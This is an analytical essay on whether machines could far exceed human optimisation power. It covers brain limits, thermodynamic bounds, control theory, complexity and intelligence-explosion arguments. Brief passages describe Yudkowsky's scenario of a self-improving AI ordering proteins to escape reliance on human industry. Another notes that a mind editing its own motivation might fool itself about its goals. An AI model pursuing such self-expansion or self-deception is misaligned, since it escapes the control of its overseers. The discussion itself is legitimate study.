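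ARC Prize suggests that the brain's energy is a closer equivalent to the cost of running an AI than a tester's pay. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a session. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 0.067 cents per game. Astra's $342 is about 500,000 times as much, but the price of an AI model has to cover chips, buildings, staff and perhaps profit as well as electricity, and ARC Prize doesn't say how much electricity Astra used. Neither figure includes the cost of training the model or of raising the person.

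With maximum reasoning in the Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games. The baseline was the median player among those who completed each level, so the result shows that Astra learns these games from less experience than a typical successful player, but not that it beats the best human players.

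People therefore cost less and Astra uses fewer actions, which gives another partial ordering. The better choice depends on what is scarce. A person would be better if actions were free, but if each action were an expensive laboratory experiment, saving half of them could easily be worth a few hundred dollars.

Machines exceed humans at chess, and one has learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most of the people who solved them. Establishing this doesn't require a general measure of intelligence, but neither result carries over to other tasks. Stockfish can't play the ARC games at all, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. METR's tasks are closer to ordinary work, but they cover mainly software. Natural selection produced the humans in these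 comparisons, but none of the three scales can measure it because it doesn't perform the tasks they use.

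## Limits of brains and limits of physics

Beating people at chess or at unfamiliar puzzle games doesn't show how far beyond them an optimiser could go on tasks in general. The usual argument that it could go very far has four premises:

1. Optimisation power depends on the outcomes a system reaches, not on its substrate.
2. Many limits on human thought come from evolution, birth, metabolism and lifespan.
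3. The laws of physics permit systems without those limits.
4. A system without them could turn its extra speed, memory or energy into better outcomes.

The first premise is true by definition. The second and third are factual claims about biology and physics, so measurements can test them. The fourth could be false even if the other three are true, because some limits may apply to every optimiser.

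### The brain's limits one by one

Evolution worked under constraints that engineers mostly don't face. Carlsmith (2020) lists several in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. The brain has to be small, use little energy, and grow and maintain itself. Its components are slow and unreliable, its building instructions have to fit in the genome, and evolution could never redesign it from scratch.

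The table compares the brain with engineered systems and with what physics allows.

| Limit | Human brain | Engineered systems | Physical bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | Up to about 1,000 spikes per second | About a billion cycles per second | About 10¹⁵ changes of state per second for each electronvolt of energy |
| Signal speed | Up to 100 metres per second | About 150,000 km per second | 300,000 km per second |
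| Size | A little over a litre | Whole buildings | No fixed limit, but delays grow with size |
| Power | About 20 watts | Hundreds of megawatts | No fixed limit, but a minimum energy per erased bit |
| Working memory | About four items | About 100 gigabytes on one processor | At least 10²⁴ bits per litre, the density of DNA |
| Communication | About 10 bits per second | 100 million bits per second over home Wi-Fi | Depends on bandwidth, power and noise |
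| Lifespan | About 80 years | Indefinite, if someone keeps replacing the hardware | No fixed limit, but correcting errors costs energy |
| Copying and editing | Nobody can copy a brain or rewrite its wiring | As easy as copying or changing a file | Physics forbids exact copies only of unknown quantum states |

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI, says in *Brain Efficiency* that computers both switch and send signals about a million times faster than brains, so the fastest signals in each travel about the same distance per switching cycle, roughly 10 centimetres. Végh and Berki (2022) point out in *On the Role of Speed in Technological and Biological Information Transfer* that every computer, biological or not, has signal delays, because no signal can travel faster than whatever carries it. But in the millisecond a nerve signal takes to cross 10 centimetres, a signal in a wire could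 travel 150 kilometres, so a machine that wide could have internal delays no longer than a brain's.

Human brain size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis and an adult has to carry, feed and cool the brain. But biology allows larger brains. *Brain Efficiency* reports that elephants have about 250 billion neurons to our 80 billion. Long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, compared with about 20 billion in ours, so more neurons evidently don't guarantee more intelligence.

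Cannell estimates that a computer as powerful as the brain could be about a tenth as wide. It would have to lose the same heat through a hundredth of the surface area, and without active cooling it would reach about 900°C. Heat constrains both brains and computers, but not equally, because the body cools the brain with blood and sweat while engineers can use pumps, fans and refrigeration.

The figure for working memory is the number of unrelated things a person can keep in mind at once. Long-term storage is much less scarce. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and at 5 bits each they could hold at most about 50 terabytes. A person who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

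Death destroys most of what a person has learned, and replacing the person is slow. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites an American estimate that raising a child to 18 costs between $216,000 and $252,000, and many people don't start productive work until later. Copying a digital mind would cost only the hardware to run the copy. Its owners could also make thousands of copies, change each one differently, test them for a long time and keep the best.

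### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews almost a century of measurements and concludes that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. For example, an advanced typist types 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when the characters are random.

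The fingers don't seem to limit this rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. One record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits per second, before he had to turn them into a solution.

The figure of about 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The rates in the review range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. These rates include only information that matters to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't.

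The senses take in far more information than a person's behaviour conveys. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, while a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about as much as all of a person's behaviour. Zheng and Meister doubt that noisy or redundant neurons explain the difference, because individual neurons can be very precise and the brain seems to contain few duplicates. Part of the explanation is that people pursue one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another.

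They suggest that this is a leftover from the first nervous systems, which steered animals towards food. An animal is in one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it had no need to consider thousands of paths at once. If they are right, the limit on thinking comes from evolutionary history, as in the second premise. But this is a hypothesis, and nobody knows what in the brain produces the limit. There is better evidence that the limit doesn't come from the tasks. When programs play people at the video game StarCraft, for example, the organisers have to slow the programs to a human rate of actions.

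A person's low rate of output also limits their optimisation power, at least when measured against a baseline of random actions. Someone who can choose among 1,024 courses of action in a second can gain at most 10 bits in that second. But this limit seldom holds people back. If a chess player makes 40 moves and has 35 options each time, the moves carry about 205 bits, which would take about 21 seconds to output at 10 bits per second. The player spends the rest of the game working out which moves to make.

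A program that writes 100 words per second is a fairer comparison for this rate than a Wi-Fi network, since the eye's raw data rate is also much higher than 10 bits per second. By the same arithmetic as for the typist, the program produces 500 bits per second, which is 50 times the human rate. The Wi-Fi comparison gives a factor of 10 million.

### Why faster parts don't mean equally fast thought

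If thinking sped up as much as the components, a machine would get through 80 years of human thought in 42 minutes. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin mention that a digital mind might pack many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. But a component's speed is a poor guide to how much it gets done.

Carlsmith cites estimates that people can recognise about ten images per second. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, so recognising an image can't take more than about 100 firings in a row. The brain manages this because huge numbers of neurons work at the same time. Suppose 100 million neurons each perform one operation at every step. A processor that does a billion operations per second, one after another, would need ten seconds to complete all 100 steps, 100 times as long as the brain.

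Using many processors at once helps only with the parts of a task that can be divided. Amdahl's law gives the improvement when a fraction *f* of the work can be shared among *n* processors:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *n*)

If 95% of a task can be split among processors, 1,000 of them finish it only about 20 times faster than one would. The extra processors may still help with larger problems. Sotala suggests that a mind with more parallel power could pursue more trains of thought and consider more factors in a decision, much as if it had a larger working memory.

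Moving data can also take more time and energy than calculating. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, would use almost 3,000 joules to read a brain-sized network's connections from memory once. Doing this 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids most of this data movement because its synapses both store the connections and do the calculations.

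The same comparison may explain why the brain is slow. Cannell argues that its circuits could switch about a thousand times faster at the same voltage, but that their power use would rise in proportion. A brain that uses 10 watts at 1,000 cycles per second would need 10 kilowatts at a million cycles per second and 10 megawatts at a billion. A large, slow memory is also more useful for learning than a small, fast one that uses the same power.

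*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky argues, from the speed of computer chips, that a skilled designer could build general intelligence with fewer operations than the brain uses. Some tasks take much more computation on a slow parallel system than on one that can take a billion steps in a row, and he argues that the reverse isn't true to the same degree. Cannell replies that a chip that executes one instruction at a time wastes billions of transistors, and that the most successful AI systems run in parallel on GPUs.

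Designers can use fast serial steps, which evolution couldn't, but nobody has shown how much general intelligence would benefit from them. Better software has let chess programs play well with far less computation, but chess is a far narrower task than general intelligence. Even a small speed advantage can matter. Sotala notes that a mind that is only 10% faster gains more than a month of extra thinking time each year.

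### What 20 watts could pay for

Physics doesn't set a maximum for the power a brain or computer can use, but it does set a minimum energy for some of the work. *Landauer's principle*, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, applies when a system erases a bit of information. As with Yudkowsky's switch and photon, the lost information has to go somewhere, and it leaves as heat. The minimum is

energy per erased bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2

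where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Twenty watts would therefore pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

Estimating how much computation the brain does is much harder. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many *FLOP/s* (basic arithmetic operations per second) a computer would need to perform tasks as well as the brain. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and saw an under 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. His main method, which estimates the computation needed to model neurons and synapses in enough detail, gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

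Some evidence points to much higher estimates of the brain's computing power. Researchers trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. The network needed about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which would come to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain, though the researchers thought a smaller network could probably do the same job.

Carlsmith also tried his main method on a computer chip whose capacity he knew. Counting every transistor as one operation per clock tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip can perform only about 10¹⁴. Someone who didn't understand the chip would overestimate its capacity by a factor of about 200,000, and we could overestimate the brain's capacity in the same way.

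Cannell's later estimate in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* is about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. He thinks this could correspond to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on ordinary AI hardware, which also performs operations for inactive connections. Sandberg and Bostrom's much higher range, 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵, is for simulating a particular person's brain rather than matching its abilities.

If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right, the brain's 20 watts is enough, at Landauer's bound, to erase about 7 million bits per operation. An arithmetic operation usually erases many bits. If it erased 1,000, 20 watts would be enough for 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, 7,000 times the estimate. At the top of Carlsmith's main range, 10¹⁷, the ratio would be only 70. Landauer's bound therefore allows systems that use much less energy than the brain, but nobody can yet say precisely how much less.

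### Is the brain close to a practical limit?

Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature allows. His reason is that neurons pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre to prepare for the next signal. For a brain running on 20 watts, his figure implies about 10¹⁶ useful erasures per second, which is compatible with Carlsmith's estimates.

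Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that this is the wrong comparison. Landauer's minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature, but a switch that uses so little energy fails almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it fails about 1 time in 100, and very reliable switching takes about 1 electronvolt, or 50 times the minimum.

He then adds the energy used by wiring. Sending a bit one nanometre through an ordinary wire uses about as much energy as switching a bit, and the brain consists mostly of wiring. At average signal rates, reliable signalling through all of it would take about 1 watt.

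Synapses need energy too. In Cannell's account, a synapse multiplies signals of varying strength and needs about 100,000 charged particles to do so with 8-bit precision. Over the whole brain, this adds 0.1 to 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, so it would be within about a factor of ten of the practical minimum for its size. A 2021 GPU with similar throughput used about 30 times as much power as the brain.

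*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a post about a prize for checking this argument, calls Cannell's claims radical and takes them to mean that the brain has reached a fundamental physical frontier. If that were true, the third premise would be false for energy.

A reply by a writer called DaemonicSigil, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, rejects all three of the added costs as laws of physics:

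| Cost | Cannell's argument | DaemonicSigil's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt | A machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit |
| Wiring | Every nanometre of wire uses energy | Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so it has no minimum cost |
| Synapses | An 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts | A digital multiplication could in principle take less than 0.32 |

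DaemonicSigil illustrates the second reply by imagining a full hard drive drifting through space. The drive can carry its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving. Light could also move information with very little loss, as could superconductors, which carry current without resistance.

Cannell answered that all this would require *reversible computers*, which avoid erasing information and recover the energy they use. Hardly anyone is developing them, and it isn't clear that they would be practical. Optical parts are too large for the short connections inside a chip, and he considers superconducting wires impractical for the foreseeable future. He said he had always meant the limits of conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently.

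That concession settles the third premise, which is about what physics permits. A practical obstacle to reversible computing is not a law of nature, and future engineers may find a way around it. But Cannell's argument is still relevant to forecasts, because if the next generation of machines has to use conventional chips, their designers can't count on cutting energy use by a factor of a million.

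Even within conventional computing, Cannell's argument is much stronger on energy than on software. In the comments, he called his case for the brain's software "softer and less quantitative". It rests mainly on the observation that separate evolutionary lineages and human researchers have arrived at similar solutions, and on his success in predicting that large neural networks would work. The solutions might be similar because they are close to the best possible, or only because they are the easiest to find.

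### Efficiency and scale

A system can do more than a brain without being more efficient, by using more power. A person can't run their brain on 2,000 watts by eating more, but an AI developer can build a larger data centre. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 first in September, at about 946 megawatts. At full capacity, it draws as much power as about 47 million brains.

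A site that uses as much power as 47 million brains can't necessarily do the work of 47 million people. Suppose each of its processors performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. The site could power about 630,000 of them. On Carlsmith's central estimate, each would do enough arithmetic to match one brain, but would use 75 times as much energy.

*Brain Efficiency* estimates that a network with as many connections as a brain would fill the memory of about 1,000 GPUs. Those GPUs would have enough computing power to run 1,000 copies of the network at once, but moving the data would use much more energy. The total of 630,000 is therefore probably too high for brain-sized networks. Also, no known software would make such a network perform like a person.

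The world's eight billion human brains together use about 160 gigawatts, 170 times as much as Colossus 2. But they can exchange only a few bits per second with one another through speech and writing, while the processors in a data centre exchange billions.

### Advantages of digital minds

Several writers have listed ways a digital mind could surpass a human one. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

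Faster chips could speed up a mind, and more chips could run more copies of it, but we can infer very little from hardware figures about the quality of its thinking. A chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster might still never invent algebra, so a better kind of thinking may require a better design rather than better components.

Sotala uses the term "optimisation power" for an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, including what it gains from allies and resources. He sorts the possible advantages into hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and the absence of human handicaps such as biases. To illustrate how much a mind could gain by improving its own algorithms, he cites a standard production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

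He also imagines new mental modules, such as one that perceives computer code as directly as people see colours. Someone could save a copy of a digital mind while it was rested and motivated, then return to that copy whenever the running one got tired. But editing a mind's motivation could go wrong, because a mind that could change its own sense of success might make itself believe it had achieved its goals instead of achieving them.

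Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) gives a similar list: more computational resources, faster communication, longer chains of serial steps, copying, editing, shared goals and more rational thinking. All three works predate today's large AI models, and the evidence from those models supports some of these expectations better than others.

Copying an AI has turned out to be as easy as expected, and companies run the same model on many machines at once. Editing one has been harder, because engineers can change any number in a trained network but rarely know which change would produce the effect they want. Sotala thought developers might deliberately build an AI that was easy to understand and modify, but Cannell thinks "giant inscrutable matrices" are probably about as good as AI designs get.

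Digital minds aren't guaranteed to think more rationally than humans either. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that AI models reproduce human biases because they learn from human writing. This weakens the claim that digital minds will automatically escape human handicaps, but not the claim that physics would allow them to escape.

### Where brains still do better

People learn language from far less data than AI models do. Someone who listened to speech for 16 hours a day at a comfortable 160 words per minute would hear about 1.1 billion words by age 20. Meta announced in April 2025 that it had trained its Llama 4 models on more than 30 trillion tokens, which are fragments of text, images or video. That is tens of thousands of times the number of words the person would hear, although the person also learns from seeing and touching things.

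Evolution could have given people a head start by encoding a very good method of learning in the human genome. The genome holds at most about 0.8 gigabytes, so it can't contain anything like the models' training data.

People also need less practice than AI to learn a game. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games. A person who played ten games every day for 50 years would play about 180,000. But once trained, an AI can learn some new things quickly, as GPT-6 Astra did with the ARC-AGI-3 games. The human advantage is therefore clearer in learning from scratch than in learning one more game.

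Brains also keep learning throughout life, whereas developers usually stop changing a model's connections once they have trained it. Artificial networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. Végh and Berki conclude from their analysis of signal delays that technological systems can't learn throughout their lives. That seems too strong, because developers can keep training a model, and experiments that Carlsmith cites reduced forgetting by making artificial synapses more complex.

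Whether a brain or a machine uses less energy depends on the task. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses that much in 43 seconds, so a person who takes several minutes to write an equally good answer uses more energy than the machine, even counting only the brain.

Long reasoning can reverse this result. Astra cost $342 per ARC-AGI-3 game. If only 1% of that paid for electricity, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, each game took about 17 kilowatt-hours, roughly 5,000 times as much energy as a human tester's brain used per game attempted.

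## Limits on what any optimiser can achieve

Even if engineers built a mind without the brain's limits on size, speed, memory and power, the argument for superintelligence would still depend on its fourth premise, that such a mind could turn those advantages into better outcomes. For some tasks it couldn't. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person is no better at guessing a coin toss it can't see, and once someone has found the shortest route between two towns, a more intelligent mind can't find a shorter one. Whether the premise holds depends on how many important tasks have limits like these.

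### Having enough responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a game between a source of disturbances and a regulator that tries to keep the outcome constant. The disturbance is one of nine moves. The regulator sees it and chooses one of three responses, and a table gives the outcome for each combination of move and response. In the tables Ashby considers, the same response to two different moves always leads to different outcomes.

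At best, the regulator can use each response once and get the same outcome for three of the nine moves. For the fourth move it has to reuse a response, which produces a new outcome. It therefore can't get below 9 ÷ 3 = 3 different outcomes. Measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, the rule is

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

which here gives 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6 bits. Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*. A photographer whose twenty subjects all need different exposures and distances, for example, needs a camera with at least twenty settings. The law is a fact about how one can fill in a table, so no new machine can overturn it.

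The law also limits what a regulator can do with a narrow channel of information. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each of which can vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits per letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day, about 6% of what he would need to counter every manoeuvre. A cleverer general would have the same problem, but more signallers would help. Ashby concluded that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he added that the future would have to test this.

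This partly supports the fourth premise, since a machine that takes in and sends out more information than a person has a higher ceiling. But Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that the surroundings may absorb some of the variety. A bacterium looking for food, for example, copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, moving about randomly more often or less often. People therefore overstate the law when they say, as they often do, that it requires at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

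### What one bit of information can do

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a related limit for controllers of any physical system. They compared a blind controller, which acts without looking at the system, with one that uses feedback. Both try to reduce the system's entropy:

entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy a blind controller could remove + information gained

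The information gained is the mutual information between the system's initial state and the controller's action.

Their simplest example is like a controller operating a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off. The controller can flip the switch or leave it alone. Without looking, it achieves nothing, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off after a flip. If it looks first, it gains one bit of information and can make sure the lamp ends up on, which removes one bit of entropy. If it sees the lamp through fog and is right only 89% of the time, it gains half a bit of information. The lamp then ends up on 89% of the time, which removes half a bit of entropy.

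If the controller had a button that turned the lamp on regardless of its previous state, it could remove the whole bit without looking, though this would produce some waste heat, as with Yudkowsky's switch and photon.

*Proof Explained* explains the theorem by grouping cases according to the action a controller with feedback chooses. Within each group, the controller does exactly what a blind controller that always takes that action would do, so it can't remove more entropy than the best blind controller. Its only advantage comes from sorting the cases into groups, which reduces the uncertainty about the system by the information gained.

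A controller can fall well below the theorem's ceiling. In one example from *Proof Explained*, a computer picks a random five-bit code. If the controller enters the same code, the computer resets its own code to 00000. Otherwise nothing changes. A blind controller can remove at most one bit of entropy, so the ceiling for a controller with four bits of information is five. A controller that sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last is right half the time and removes 2.2 bits.

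### A password worth a million bits

There is no fixed limit on how many extra bits of optimisation a system can get from one bit of observation. Wentworth had conjectured that the limit was one.

His counterexample is a message channel protected by a random 50-bit password. Anyone who enters the right password can send a million bits of their choice, but after a wrong password the output is all zeros. Someone who doesn't know the password has less than one chance in a quadrillion of guessing it, so they can expect to send less than a billionth of a bit, compared with a million bits for someone who knows it. Knowing even a one-bit password makes a difference of about half a million bits, and the channel can be as long as one likes.

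This is consistent with the theorem because Touchette and Lloyd measure how much uncertainty about the system disappears, while Wentworth measures how many different outcomes the controller could choose between. He imagines giving the system a random goal, and defines its bits of optimisation as how much an observer could learn about that goal from the outcome. Suppose the output is known to start as a million zeros. Replacing them with a chosen message removes no entropy, because there was none to begin with, even though the writer could have chosen any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ messages.

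If the output starts out random instead, overwriting it does remove a million bits of entropy. But the theorem compares this with the most entropy a blind controller could remove from any starting conditions. These include the case where the password is always the same, and a blind controller that happened to enter it would also remove a million bits.

In a given situation, information can therefore improve a controller's result by many more bits than it contains. *Proof Explained* also considers a version of the five-bit game in which a wrong guess scrambles the code. If the code is equally likely to be one of two strings, a controller that learns which one it is can always reset it and leave no uncertainty. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time and leaves about 3.5 bits of uncertainty, so one bit of information improves the result by about 3.5 bits.

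A few bits of information can have enormous effects, but only if the world contains something for them to unlock. One reader found the password example artificial, because the world as a whole isn't a locked system in which a short formula produces enormous results. The reply was that it sometimes is. Someone who knows which catalyst to use can make ammonia for huge amounts of fertiliser, and that knowledge takes very few bits to write down. An optimiser also has to get the information from somewhere. Without any clue to a random password, a genius is no more likely to guess it than anyone else.

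### Problems that grow too fast

Even an optimiser with all the relevant information may not have enough computation to use it. For example, a logical formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false to try. A computer that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more variables in the same time.

The writer Ramez Naam used problems of this kind to argue that AI would not improve itself explosively. He wrote that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its human design team could only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. Twice the team's ability is enough to design a mind √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the AI's own level.

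In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern disputes nearly every step of the general argument that computational complexity limits AI. As he sets it out, the argument is that most tasks that matter are computationally hard, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than other agents. Doing so would bring slightly greater rewards, which would have only small long-term consequences.

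Gwern objects to Naam's calculation because an AI could produce a successor 100% as intelligent as itself by copying its own files. Naam also assumed a fixed amount of computation, but an AI that found each improvement harder than the last could buy or build more computers. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technologist, argued that some mathematical problems would always be hard for computers. Gwern answers that chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and machines beat people at both.

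Theorems about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need those. For example, nobody knows an efficient method that always solves the *travelling salesman problem*, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Yet by 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

This example also supports the other side, because if a tour is within 0.0474% of the best, no superintelligence can shorten it by more than that. Good approximations make hard problems manageable for machines, but because they are close to optimal, they can leave little for a better machine to improve.

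Complexity theory also ignores constant factors. Two machines can face the same steep growth in difficulty, but the one with faster hardware and better code can still solve problems that the other can't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, says that robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, not an efficient method for every hard problem.

An optimiser can often change the problem as well. A cluttered warehouse is hard for a robot to navigate, but the owner can paint lines on the floor for it to follow. A self-driving car may see less well through a camera than a person does, but it can also measure distances with lasers. Yudkowsky's demand that a definition of intelligence allow creative shortcuts applies here, because a proof that one version of a task is hard doesn't show that every way of reaching the goal is hard.

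Gwern also argues that small advantages can decide contests. In 2016, the chess engine Komodo had a rating of 3,358. Under the rating formula, Komodo would be expected to score 94% of the points against Carlsen at his peak rating of 2,882. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a horse that runs slightly faster than the others gets the whole prize. This is a strong reply when agents compete for the same thing, but a treatment that works slightly better than the old one helps patients only slightly more, however much it hurts the rival manufacturer's sales.

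### When longer searches pay

There is reason to expect diminishing returns even without theorems. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* explains that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of components in them. With ten options for each component, there are ten times as many four-part plans as three-part plans. If every additional component adds the same amount of value, an optimiser has to search ten times as long for each successive gain of the same size.

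But the equal gains are an assumption. Peptides combine into proteins, and proteins into the machinery of cells, and each level can do things the previous one can't. If each component multiplied a plan's value by ten, searching ten times as long would make the result ten times better. So whether extra thinking has steeply diminishing returns depends on what the optimiser is building, as with the flat and steep problems in Armstrong's discussion.

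### Forecasting and steering

Some systems magnify small errors so quickly that even a very precise forecast soon becomes useless. Mathematicians call them *chaotic*. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is useful as long as the error stays below one unit:

days of useful forecast = log₂(1 ÷ initial error)

An initial error of about a thousandth allows a ten-day forecast. Instruments a thousand times more precise extend it to 20 days, and instruments a million times more precise extend it to 30. Forecasting a whole year would require measuring the initial state to one part in 2³⁶⁵, or about 10¹¹⁰. That is far more precision than physics allows, so a superintelligence would face practically the same limit as a weather service.

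Steering the same system takes much less precision. If the uncertainty doubles each night, a controller can measure each morning which half of the range the system is in, which takes one bit, and then push it back towards the target. Touchette and Lloyd prove more generally that if a chaotic system's uncertainty grows by a factor of 2^λ at each step, a controller needs at least λ bits of information per step to keep it in place. In the example, steering for a year takes at least 365 bits. The forecast would have needed the same number of bits of extra precision at the start, but the controller gets them one at a time from crude measurements.

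Touchette and Lloyd apply this to an existing method for controlling chaos. The method waits until the system comes close to a target point, then makes small adjustments that depend on the system's position. In their simulations it needed more information than the minimum, as they expected, because it doesn't apply the same adjustment everywhere.

Steering helps only if the controller has some means of influencing the system. A company can correct a chemical process every second, but a meteorologist cannot move a hurricane, even when they know exactly where it is. Unpredictability therefore limits an optimiser most when it must commit to a course of action far in advance, or when it can observe but not intervene.

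### Waiting for the rest of the world

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that even very powerful AI could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than people can. He proposes thinking about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, by analogy with economics. Extra intelligence helps only until something else becomes scarce, just as an air force with no spare planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots.

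Besides intelligence, Amodei lists other factors that limit what can be achieved, including data, the laws of physics, and human institutions such as the rules for clinical trials. The speed of the outside world is also a limit, because thinking faster doesn't make cells divide or animals grow any faster.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop: four years of thinking and three successive two-year trials. Instant thinking would cut the total only to six years, just as the serial part of a program limits the speedup from parallel processors under Amdahl's law. If better thinking also made the first trial succeed, the total would fall to two years. A cleverer optimiser can therefore save more time than one that is only faster, but the drug still needs one trial.

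Amodei, whose company sells AI, expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time. He predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. His forecast is far more modest than the speed of computer chips would suggest, because he takes the delays seriously.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts more weight on an optimiser's ability to avoid delays. He examines the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, in which an AI improves itself, uses its greater ability to improve itself further, and soon far surpasses humans. Such an AI would choose investments with quick returns. An investment that multiplies its resources by 1.001 every hour is much better than one that multiplies them by 100 in a year, because over the same year the first multiplies them by about 6,300. The AI would rewrite its code or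 rent more computers before it built a chip factory.

His comparison with the first nuclear reactor shows how much the delay matters. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. Because some appeared only after a delay, the reaction took two minutes to double. If all of them had appeared immediately, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that designs proteins and orders them from laboratories that deliver within 72 hours. The proteins build better tools, so the AI no longer depends on slow human industry. This works only if the AI can predict what the proteins will do. If it has to learn by trial and error, it may need many deliveries, each taking up to three days however fast it thinks. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much an optimiser can learn from existing data without new experiments.

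### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky's main evidence against steeply diminishing returns is human evolution. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, leaving the saved energy for other uses. But as our ancestors' brains became more efficient, they also grew, to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concludes that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that large gains in intelligence didn't require a hundredfold increase in hardware.

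*Complexity no Bar to AI* takes a less optimistic view of the evidence from animal brains but reaches a similar conclusion. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. Gwern remarks that a cat, with eleven times as many neurons as a mouse, isn't as good at catching mice as one might expect. He accepts that each additional neuron has probably brought less benefit than the one before. Even so, humans have gone to the Moon and driven many other species to extinction, so diminishing returns needn't mean small consequences.

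Both inferences have gaps. Yudkowsky admits that returns may have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. Evolution also selects for reproduction rather than achievement, and John von Neumann, often called the cleverest person of his time, had only one child.

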